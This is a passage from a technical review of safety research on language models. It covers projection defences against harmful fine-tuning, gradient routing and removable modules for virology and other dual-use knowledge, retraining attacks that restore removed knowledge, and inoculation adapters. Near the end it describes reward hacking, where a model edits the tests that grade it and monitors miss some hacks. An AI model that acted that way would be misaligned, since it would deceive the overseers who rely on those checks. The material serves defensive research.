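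Either way, the table counts against the rationale for Safe LoRA. In all five models, keeping the part of a harmful update inside the alignment subspace did more harm than keeping a random part of similar energy, so confining an update to these directions doesn't make it safe. Safe LoRA's own results may still be sound, since the method rescales the update and works on adapters.

### Mathematics with 20% harmful data

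To test selective removal, Ponkshe and colleagues then trained the aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and projected out the alignment subspace. Harm and mathematics accuracy fell together as they removed more directions. If the subspace held the harmful part, accuracy would have stayed high while harm fell. Compared with removing random directions, removing the top ones reduced accuracy faster and harm at about the same rate. The larger models in the table would lead one to expect the opposite, which suggests that any selectivity in those models is of little practical use.

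The paper graphs the results of this removal. Its tables for the same mixture are labelled "parallel", and their scores rise with the size of the subspace, so they seem to cover keeping only the part of the update inside the subspace. Mathematics and harm scores also rise together in these tables. Qwen2.5 3B started at 61% in mathematics and 1.47 for harm. It scored 65% and 1.69 with half of the directions, 68% and 1.76 with three-quarters, and 73% and 1.99 with the whole update.

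A projection might also lower harm by damaging the model or making it refuse everything. Ponkshe and colleagues tested for this on the two smaller Qwen models. General-knowledge scores stayed within about a point, and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless questions. The main results also held when the team used a Llama model whose safety training used a different method, and when they projected one layer at a time in a Qwen model.

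### Overlap between updates and between activations

A safety subspace might exist outside the top directions of $V$. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the strongest directions of the mathematics, harmful and alignment updates, using the overlap measure that Hu and colleagues applied to adapters for GPT-3. Harmful training and alignment change safety in opposite ways, so a subspace that controls safety should appear in both of their updates.

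All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the harmful and alignment updates were never the pair that overlapped most. With the released chat models, the largest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates. This could be partly because those two runs started from the same weights and used the same training procedure, whereas Meta or Alibaba had produced the alignment update. That explanation works less well for the models the team had safety-trained themselves, because the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update, even though the safety update had started from the pretrained model.

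Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a separate safety subspace in the models' activations. They recorded activations for 5,000 mathematics prompts and for 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections. The activations for the two harmful collections didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics.

This test is less informative than the others because two groups of activations can share their strongest directions and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmful prompts give activations $(t, 1)$ and mathematics prompts give $(t, -1)$, where $t$ ranges from −100 to 100. The strongest direction is the first axis for both groups, so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the second entry separates them perfectly.

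Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that strongly affect refusal in a particular model. They dispute that these directions form a stable, safety-only subspace that a developer can protect without affecting anything else.

### Choosing directions by their effect

SVD ranks directions by how much the weights changed, which may not match how much those changes affect the model's behavior. Suppose safety training changed one weight by 10 and another by 1, but the first multiplies an activation that is zero for every harmful request. SVD would rank the first change higher even though only the second affects refusal. The experiments therefore don't rule out a linear subspace chosen using safety data. Ponkshe and colleagues also say they did not explore non-linear structure.

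*SafeAnchor* (2026) uses such data to rank directions in the adapter's weights by Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small step in each direction changes the model's predicted probabilities on safety examples. A few directions dominated the ranking. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) instead looks for safety-related features with a sparse autoencoder. It proves that this recovers the safety subspace more accurately than working with raw activations, under assumptions that include the existence of such a subspace.

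Defenders of projection don't seem to have answered Ponkshe and colleagues directly. The nearest thing to a reply is a method called SPF, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. At each training step, SPF computes a task gradient $G^u$ and the gradient for a single example of a refusal. If the two conflict, it takes the strongest write directions $U$ of the refusal gradient and removes them from the task gradient:

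$$G = G^u - UU^{\top}G^u$$

With ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 84.9% of test problems and complied with 7.6% of harmful requests. With SPF it solved 84.7% and complied with none. Mistral-7B, trained to write database queries, complied with 34.5% of harmful requests without SPF and 4.2% with it, while its task score fell only from 85.6 to 85.1. These results contradict the broader conclusion that filtering out harm must reduce usefulness by a comparable amount. They are still consistent with the experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues, because those experiments filtered a finished update using directions fixed in advance, while SPF recalculates its directions during training.

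Zhang and colleagues also argue that safety is low-rank. The ten strongest directions held 85–90% of the energy of the safety gradients they measured, compared with 32–48% for mathematics and code. But this may have more to do with refusals being short and alike than with safety. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, one per token, so a few similar sentences tend to produce few strong directions. Training a model to give the same harmless reply every time would be a good control.

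Another oddity is that Mistral complied with 23.6% of harmful requests before the mathematics training and only 1.8% after training with SPF. A method that only removes conflicting changes should at best preserve the model's original safety, unless the mathematics updates it keeps also make the model safer.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) presents a method that confines an adapter to directions that leave certain activations unaffected. The conference version reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, when trained on mathematics, showed less harm with this method than with AsFT (3.6% against 14.4%) and slightly better accuracy (28.0% against 26.0%).

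Using adapters may make separation easier. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), safety training with LoRA produced directions whose similarity to the main directions of the original weights was below 0.1, compared with above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The LoRA directions resemble the intruder dimensions in Llama 2. However, they could still be similar to the directions that mathematics training uses.

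### Drift back into the subspace

Springer and colleagues accept that a low-dimensional safety subspace exists, but argue that a fixed projection will often fail to protect it. They define the subspace by Fisher information, as SafeAnchor does. Their theory assumes that when a model is fine-tuned on an unrelated task, the weight updates start out almost perpendicular to the subspace, but the curvature of the task's loss gradually turns them towards it.

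In a simplified version, let $x$ be the distance travelled along the task direction and $s$ the distance into the safety subspace. Suppose $x$ grows steadily, so that $x = t$ after training for time $t$, and that the curvature increases $s$ at a rate $\gamma x$. Then $s = \gamma t^2/2$. Near a well-trained model the loss of safety is proportional to $s^2$, so it grows as $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. An engineer who checks only the first step will see no damage.

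The fourth power applies only early in training, and only if all the assumptions hold. One assumption, which Springer and colleagues call idealised, is that the original model is already optimal for the safety skill. Zhang and colleagues also expect some drift from curvature, but they derive an upper bound on it that shrinks as the learning rate does. So the two teams disagree mainly about the size of the drift, and they could settle this by measuring it in the same training run.

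### Where a fact is and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best where the model stores it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. To locate a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they added noise to the words "Space Needle". In one example, this lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability came back.

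Next they used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one. ROME makes a rank-1 change to a single MLP matrix, the same form of change as a very small adapter makes. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in layers where restoring activations had recovered the fact. But the correlation between recovery and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where these edits are usually made, and close to zero in most other layers. The amount of recovery explained 1.6% of the variation in editing success, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%.

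Much of the 94.7% may reflect failure in a single layer, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Scores in the other layers also varied little, so there was little for location to predict. But this supports the main point, because a false fact that an editor can write into almost any layer clearly fails the uniqueness test. Hase and colleagues also tried a version of editing that matched their method of locating facts. Success was then related to location, but editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than choosing layers by location.

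### The subspace-patching illusion

An intervention can also work through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). In patching, an experimenter replaces an activation's component along some direction with its value from another input. Minder and colleagues did something similar when they restored the original model's activations along one direction.

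The problem appears even in a model with three hidden numbers. For an input $x$, let the hidden activation be $(x, 0, x)$ and the output be twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

We can patch the activation for $x = 1$, which is (1, 0, 1), with the value from $x = 5$ along the direction (1, 1, 0). The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have worked perfectly, although it left the third number unchanged. It activated the second number, which is normally inactive, because the patched direction combines it with the first, which varies with the input.

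Makelov and colleagues report such directions in language models, on a grammatical task and in factual recall. They also connect the effect to rank-1 editing, which may explain why ROME can change a fact in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it. A safety projection could succeed in the same way. If adding a direction makes a model refuse, that direction can control refusal, but the model's safety training may work through a different direction.

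Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, and they attribute the cases found in real models to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its patches.

In the three-number model, the direction (1, 0, 1) also includes the number with no effect, but patching along it gives (5, 0, 5), which is what the model produces for $x = 5$, whereas no input produces (3, 2, 1). Comparing patched activations with ordinary ones is therefore a useful check, although in a real model it is much harder to tell which activations are ordinary.

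## Removable modules for virology and other dual-use knowledge

The projection defences for Llama and Qwen started from a finished model and searched for where training had put its safety. Developers can instead choose before training where a model will learn something. This could be useful for dual-use knowledge such as virology, which can help people make vaccines or weapons. If a model learned virology in a removable module, a company could keep the module for vetted researchers and delete it for everyone else.

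### Masking gradients by example

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed deciding, for each training example, which parts of the network may learn from it. In its simplest form, a training step on an example $z$ changes a weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, m_w(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the error, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m_w(z)$ is a mask that the experimenter sets. If the mask is 1, the weight learns as usual. If it is 0, the weight still contributes to the prediction but learns nothing from that example. LoRA uses the same mask for every example, 1 for the adapter's weights and 0 for the base model's. Gradient routing lets the mask depend on the example, so a single training run can send virology to one place and everything else to another.

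Cloud and colleagues remove knowledge with a procedure they call expand, route, ablate. They add new neurons to some layers, then train the model from scratch. They reduce or even reverse learning in those layers' original neurons on words from the target subject, so that mainly the new neurons learn from those words. After training, they delete the new neurons and train the model briefly on other text to repair the damage.

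They tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing twenty word tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at that point the removal wasn't specific to biology. The team then trained the model for 32 steps on web text and tried to restore the biology knowledge by retraining on two examples. This repaired most of the damage, and the remaining increase in loss was larger for biology (0.18) than for web text (0.03).

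Cloud and colleagues also tried gradient routing in a small reinforcement-learning game, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends it to adapters on pretrained models.

### Absorption

When the team left the twenty routed tokens out of the biology measurement, the remaining increase was 0.17, so the deleted neurons had evidently learned more than those tokens. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one entry of the activations, but the output directions for "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los" were also among those most closely aligned with that entry.

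They call this effect absorption. Training on labelled examples creates useful features in the designated part of the network. These features also help predict related unlabelled examples, which reduces the error on them and so weakens the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

Suppose a toy model has two weights and its prediction on virology text is $c + m$, where $c$ is in the model's core and $m$ is in a removable module. Both weights start at zero, and the correct prediction is 1. Half the virology examples are labelled, and training on them updates only $m$. The other half are unlabelled, and training on them updates both weights equally. Since $m$ changes on every example and $c$ on only half of them, training ends near $m = 2/3$ and $c = 1/3$. Deleting the module then removes two-thirds of what the model learned. If the module is instead switched off for the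 unlabelled examples, the core has to predict them alone, and $c$ ends up at 1.

Cloud and colleagues tested absorption in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, treating stories that mention forests or trees as the knowledge to remove. They compared routing with data filtering, which means training a new model without the labelled stories. When all the labels were present, filtering was the most robust to retraining. When some were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of the unwanted stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this effect grew as the team routed more data.

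### Biology in a Wikipedia model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. On labelled examples of the unwanted subject, they calculate all the gradients but apply only those for the designated weights. On some of the other text, they set the designated weights to zero, which trains the rest of the model to work without them. Unlabelled text passes through the whole model and updates all the weights.

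Researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, designating one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Articles classified as biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general performance, their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Training it to the same general performance as an ordinary model took about 5–6% more computation.

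The team then retrained each model on a mixture containing biology until it matched an ordinary model's performance on the subject.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Routing, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

RMU starts from a model that has already learned the subject and scrambles its activations on relevant text. The model relearns the subject quickly because much of the knowledge is still in its weights. Routing seems to have avoided this, although part of its resistance to relearning came from slightly worse general performance. When the team retrained a less-trained weak-filter model whose general loss matched the routed model's, the two retraining runs converged in their later stages.

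Shilov and colleagues also measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the rest of the model. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled when training a bilingual story model, then deleted the Spanish weights. The model's remaining Spanish ability was about that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Without any masking, Spanish text produced larger relative updates in the Spanish weights than in the others, which is direct evidence of absorption. Absorption in a real model can therefore be stronger than in the two-weight example, where unlabelled text moves both weights equally.

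### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, adds a small MLP for each sensitive domain beside the large core MLP in every layer. For an input $h$, the layer produces

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h) + m_2E_2(h) + \dots + m_NE_N(h)$$

where $E_1$ is the core MLP, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. These modules have the same position as the parallel adapters that He and colleagues described, but they train together with the rest of the model from the start. The kind of text determines what is active and what learns.

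| Training text | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, sometimes with one random module | All active parts |
| Labelled virology | Core and virology module | The module always, the core some of the time |
| Unlabelled | Core and all modules | Everything |

"Core" here includes the attention blocks and all other shared weights. In the main experiments on dual-use knowledge, the core learned from half of the labelled virology batches. In tests on children's stories, letting the core learn from more of the sensitive batches improved both general performance and performance on the sensitive topics. However, it also left the model better at those topics after the module was deleted, so a developer has to choose a compromise.

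The random modules on general text guard against the kind of mismatch that arose when Houlsby and colleagues deleted modules from BERT. If a random module is always active when the core trains on general text, the core comes to depend on the modules and performs poorly without them. If no module is ever active on general text, the finished model performs worse on such text whenever one is switched on. Activating a module on a modest share of general batches avoids both problems.

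After training, an operator sets $m_i$ to zero for each domain a user may not access. With four modules, one model offers sixteen combinations.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues express performance as a compute ratio. They train an ordinary transformer of the same size, the baseline, on all the data and record how its loss on each domain falls during training. For another model, they find the step at which the baseline had the same loss and divide it by the step corresponding to the baseline's final loss:

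$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{baseline steps needed to reach the model's loss}}{\text{baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss}}$$

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training. It doesn't mean the model knows 60% as much. If the loss falls as $s^{-0.1}$, where $s$ is the number of steps, then a model with a ratio of 0.5 has a loss only $2^{0.1} \approx 1.07$ times the baseline's. A moderate ratio can therefore correspond to a small difference in loss late in training, when further progress takes many steps. The loss also doesn't measure whether someone could use the model to do anything dangerous.

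Complete removal would give a ratio of zero, but even a model trained without the domain doesn't get close to zero. The grammar and general knowledge it learned from other text also help it predict virology papers.

### Aliens and deadlines in a story model

The first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four of the topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had their own module. For the LoRA comparison, Roland and colleagues trained a base model on the other 44 topics, froze it, and trained a separate adapter for each of the four. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that further trains a model already trained on all the data to make it as uncertain as possible on the unwanted text. The last column gives the ratio after brief retraining on the removed topics.

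| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA appears to remove the most, but it is also weaker on general stories because its base model trained for less time, leaving room for the adapters within the same total compute budget. For filtering, GRAM and LoRA, the score on removed topics is a little over four-fifths of the score on general stories, so LoRA's lower scores may reflect a weaker model more than a cleaner removal. Unlike these three, MaxEnt returns almost to the baseline after retraining.

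In one sample, the prompt describes a boy called Samuel who wakes to a strange whirring noise outside his house. With the alien module, the GRAM model continued the story with a small glowing alien. With that module deleted, Samuel instead found tiny robots working in the fields. The story remained coherent, and the model replaced the alien with something from its remaining topics.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

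The main comparison used models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Four other domains had about 40 million tokens each, or 0.25% of the total: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The general data included papers in the same format as those on the sensitive subjects, so that a module couldn't score well merely by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

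Each GRAM module and each LoRA adapter had 49.2 million parameters, which gave the adapters a rank of about 128 on the two MLP matrices in each layer. The adapters' base model trained only on the general data, and each adapter then trained on one domain mixed with some general text.

GRAM and LoRA both worked nearly as well as filtering the training data. With either method, the model's general performance was near the baseline's, and it scored well on the domains it kept. Deleting a domain's module or adapter left the model about as bad at that domain as a model trained without documents from it. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM and LoRA each needed only as much computation as a single run.

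To test how robust the removal was, the team retrained each model on about half a million tokens from a deleted domain for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. GRAM and LoRA resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but retraining reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. The test simulates a fairly weak attacker, since the retraining set was only 1.3% of the size of each domain's original training data. Roland and colleagues expect that even a filtered model would partly recover with much more data.

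There is also some evidence that the modules are specific to their domains. When the team gradually raised a module's strength from 0 to 1, performance on its domain rose steadily and performance on general text stayed flat, with both GRAM and LoRA. In a sentence about a dormant herpes virus, deleting the module made terms such as "latency" and "viral" harder to predict but hardly affected ordinary words. However, the sentence was chosen as an illustration, and neither result shows what happens to neighbouring subjects such as immunology.

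### What makes the adapter removable

The effect of deleting an adapter depends on what the base model can do without it. Unlike the Qwen2.5 model with thirteen trained numbers, the base model in this experiment had never seen the relevant material, in this case the virology papers. The adapter had to supply what those papers add, so deleting it removes that knowledge and leaves a filtered model. Someone who wants the knowledge back has to teach it to the model again, which is why retraining is about as slow as it is for a model that was filtered from the start.

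An adapter of this size has room for the new material. By the rough estimate used earlier for Llama 2, its 49.2 million parameters could hold about 98 million bits, while memorising 40 million tokens would take at most about 40 million bits. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that training on so little domain data, in a single pass, favours LoRA, and that LoRA might fall behind with more training.

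The low rank itself seems to contribute nothing to the isolation. In models with 100 million parameters, the team trained GRAM with LoRA adapters as its modules and gave the filtered base model small MLPs instead of adapters. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the module's shape. The developer also chose the module's location, and nothing suggests that virology needed that part of the model.

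### Summing adapters for several domains

Some users might want two domains at once, such as a cybersecurity firm with a nuclear client. With GRAM, virology performance was the same whether the virology module was active alone or with the other three. Summing all four LoRA adapters made performance worse in every category, including general text and virology.

This fits the losses that Aharon and colleagues found when they added four public adapters to Llama 3.1, but it is harder to explain because those adapters came from unrelated projects, whereas these four shared a base model and training procedure. GRAM also wasn't trained with all the modules active together in this experiment.

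Roland and colleagues say they can't clearly explain the difference. Training on general text can't fully explain it, because the LoRA adapters were also trained on general text. One remaining difference is that GRAM's core trains alongside its modules and can adjust to different ones being active, while the LoRA base model is trained before any adapters are added. Training the adapters on a base model that had itself been trained with random additions would test whether this matters.

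### Half of the labels missing

All these results assume that every document has a correct label, which is unrealistic for web data. Roland and colleagues therefore removed half the labels at random and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module active.

With all modules or adapters deleted, GRAM's ratio on the sensitive domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 against 0.99. To get this result, the team had to shrink each GRAM module from 10% to 1.25% of the size of the baseline's MLP.

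The LoRA result supports the explanation of why the adapter was removable before. The adapter's form hadn't changed, but its base model had now been trained on half of the virology papers, and deleting the adapter cannot remove what the base has learned. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM did better because its virology module had already learned from the labelled papers and absorbed much of the information in the unlabelled ones, but they haven't tested this mechanism directly.

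Real labelling errors are also unlikely to be random. A classifier might catch papers with "virus" in the title and consistently miss laboratory protocols that never use the word. The module would then have no labelled protocols to learn from, and absorption would depend on how similar the protocols are to the papers. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

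The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the general data from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens and keeping the sensitive data at 1% of that. At every size, GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering. The compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning general language, which it can learn from any text. A larger baseline learns more that is specific to virology, and a model without the papers lacks that knowledge.

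However, the ratio always compares a model with a baseline of the same size, so it can fall while absolute ability rises. If a 5-billion-parameter model had a ratio of 0.5 on virology after deletion, it would match a baseline of that size trained on about 50 billion tokens, three times as many as the 800-million-parameter models used in total. Roland and colleagues confirm that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A fixed safety standard, such as requiring that a model cannot help someone with a dangerous procedure, might therefore be harder to meet as models grow.

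Retraining also appeared to restore less in larger models, but the attacker used half a million tokens at every model size, while the training data grew with the model. That amount equaled more than a fifth of a domain's data for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker who increased the retraining data in proportion might restore more.

The two largest sizes had only one run each. GRAM's score on kept virology at 5 billion parameters was also unusually high, because the team had changed how it combined gradients from small batches without readjusting how often the model saw sensitive data.

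Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate two capabilities that overlap substantially. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not applied GRAM to production models as of July 2026. A user can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering is.

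### Six million sources in one pool of neurons

GRAM needs a module for each domain, which would be impractical if any one of millions of documents might need to be removed. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) introduced a method for that case, called NULLs, at about the same time. Each MLP has 500 shared neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. Each document uses 100 sinks, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the document's source. To make the model forget a source, the operator stops using that source's combination of sinks.

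They trained a model with a billion parameters on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a separate source. Each sink neuron is then shared by roughly 75,000 articles, and two articles have on average only one or two of their hundred sinks in a layer in common. An article's facts are accessible through a particular combination of neurons rather than held in any single one, so they are less strictly localized than in a GRAM module.

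Unlike GRAM, NULLs never blocks the shared neurons from learning. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a fact from one article is stored in that article's sinks because few other articles change them, while updates from every article interfere with the shared neurons. Once the sinks predict the fact, the shared neurons learn little more from it. This resembles absorption, but it doesn't require labels for dangerous material.

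When the team replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar other article, the model mostly lost facts found only in the first article and kept facts that other articles repeat. The results were close to those of a model retrained without the article. Keeping the shared facts is a drawback for access control, because much of virology appears in many articles, and switching off one article's sinks would leave most of the subject in place. A developer would have to define virology as a single source before training, much as Ghosal and colleagues did with the seven Harry Potter books. In that experiment, the model relearned the books no faster than one that had never seen them, while ten steps of retraining reversed the effect of an unlearning method.

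### Training after the modules are in place

Before releasing a pretrained model, companies train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Neither Roland and colleagues nor Ghosal and colleagues tested whether the separation survives this training. The general weights might take over what the module used to do, or the model might come to rely on the module for unrelated tasks.

A later method gives some evidence that separation can survive further training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, work with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. They start from a finished model that has the hazardous knowledge. They copy the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text, then train the model so that hazardous text updates only the copies and general text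 updates only the originals. Finally, they delete the copies and apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

In a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 42.8%. The accuracy of a model that had undergone only RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

Jin and colleagues, however, reattach the removable experts for this further training and delete them again before release, so the experts can absorb some of the hazardous knowledge that returns. The result is encouraging for a developer's own post-training, but an outsider who fine-tunes the released model would do so without those experts.

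## Adapters trained to take up unwanted behaviour and then removed

Virology papers are fairly easy to recognise, so a developer can choose in advance which module to train on them. Unwanted behaviour is harder to separate out, because a single training example can teach it together with something useful. A model trained to program by reinforcement learning may get better at programming and also learn to edit the tests that grade its work. Editing the tests is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

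Developers use monitors, which are programs or language models, to read a model's attempts and flag those that look like reward hacking. They can discard the flagged attempts or lower their reward. But monitors miss some hacks, and if only the detectable hacks lose reward, the undetectable ones become the easiest way to earn it. Researchers have therefore tried giving the unwanted behaviour its own adapter and deleting that adapter after training.

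### Learning less from what the model already does

The simplest version relies on a model learning from its errors. If the model already shows the unwanted behaviour, further examples change it very little. Suppose a toy model shows an unwanted trait with strength $f + t$, where $f$ comes from a frozen adapter and $t$ is a trainable weight, and the target strength is 1 in every training example. Without the adapter, training raises $t$ from 0 to 1. If the adapter already supplies 0.9, training raises $t$ only to 0.1, so removing the adapter afterwards leaves the trait at a strength of 0.1 instead of 1.

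In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained a LoRA for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful conversations and called it a security vector. They then froze the LoRA and fine-tuned the model's own weights with it attached, whereas usually the model is frozen and the adapter is trained. After fine-tuning, they switched the adapter off.

After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 other harmful examples, a model gave answers with the worst possible harm score to 55% of harmful requests. With the security vector attached during training, the figure was 0%. A model that had learned nothing would also score 0%, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with 100 invented character profiles mixed into the training data. The protected model recalled every profile and still gave no answers with the worst score, whereas the ordinarily fine-tuned model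 recalled 97% of the profiles and gave answers with the worst score to 54% of harmful requests.

This was a fairly easy case, because the profiles and the harmful answers were separate examples. The protection also depended on how far the weights moved. When the team fine-tuned at five times the learning rate they had used for the security vector, the model still learned some of the harmful behaviour. Training a new security vector at the higher rate restored the protection. They suspect the first one had not adapted to such large changes in the weights around it.

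### Inoculation adapters

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to data in which the same examples teach both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one experiment, the data consists of reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The goal is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned, as models often do after training on such advice.

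They first train a LoRA on 5,000 general conversations that another model has rewritten to be flagrantly misaligned. This is the inoculation adapter. They freeze it, attach a new LoRA called the task adapter, and train only the task adapter on the French sports advice. At this stage the weights are

$$W_0 + \Delta_{\text{inoculation}} + \Delta_{\text{task}}$$

Finally, they detach the inoculation adapter, which leaves $W_0 + \Delta_{\text{task}}$. Askin and colleagues also trained a second adapter on top of a harmful one, but their method needed good data and left the harmful update in the model.

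Two earlier methods have the same aim. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model to misbehave during training and drops the instruction afterwards. Preventative steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting helps only if the model obeys the instruction, while an inoculation adapter needs only examples from which a LoRA can learn the trait.

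The experiments covered nine pairs of traits.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | Technical vocabulary | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
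| Qwen3-32B | Promoting products | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, without instruction training | Capital letters | Flattering agreement with the user |

The test requires the model to learn a wanted trait, so a method cannot score well just by blocking learning. Riché and colleagues rescaled the scores for both traits so that the untrained model gets 0. A score of 1 is the result of training on clean data for the wanted trait, and of ordinary training on the mixed data for the unwanted trait.

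On average, inoculation adapters suppressed the unwanted trait more than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did, but they also preserved less of the wanted trait. The confidence intervals were wide and the results varied greatly between pairs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The comparison may understate the advantage because the rival methods got the best of three prompts in four of the nine experiments, whereas each inoculation adapter was a first attempt. It may also overstate it, since the team chose the last three pairs because prompts fail to elicit those unwanted traits.

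### Whether the contents of the adapter matter

Riché and colleagues tested whether the benefit depends on what the adapter has learned, since any frozen adapter disturbs training to some extent. When they replaced the inoculation adapter with random weights of the same overall size, the result was about the same as ordinary training in all nine experiments. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait sometimes helped, but it suppressed the unwanted trait significantly less than the adapter trained on that trait.

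The adapter did not need to be trained on the same kind of data as the task. In six of the experiments, the team also trained inoculation adapters on the task's own questions, with answers rewritten to show only the unwanted trait. These worked no better on average than adapters trained on unrelated conversations. A developer could therefore reuse one adapter for several tasks, at least if its training data is as varied as it was in these experiments.

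The cipher experiment shows how an adapter can take up a new ability. The cipher moves the first letter of each word seven places along the alphabet, the second letter eight places, and so on, with the shift returning to zero after 20. The French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". The Llama model couldn't write this cipher when asked, so an instruction to use it had little effect, and inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher.

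The team trained an inoculation adapter on the cipher alone, then kept it attached and frozen while they trained the task adapter on 50,000 answers in encoded French. After they detached the inoculation adapter, the model answered in French but could not reliably use the cipher, although its training data had contained no unencoded French. The inoculation adapter had presumably supplied the encoding, so the task adapter only had to learn the French.

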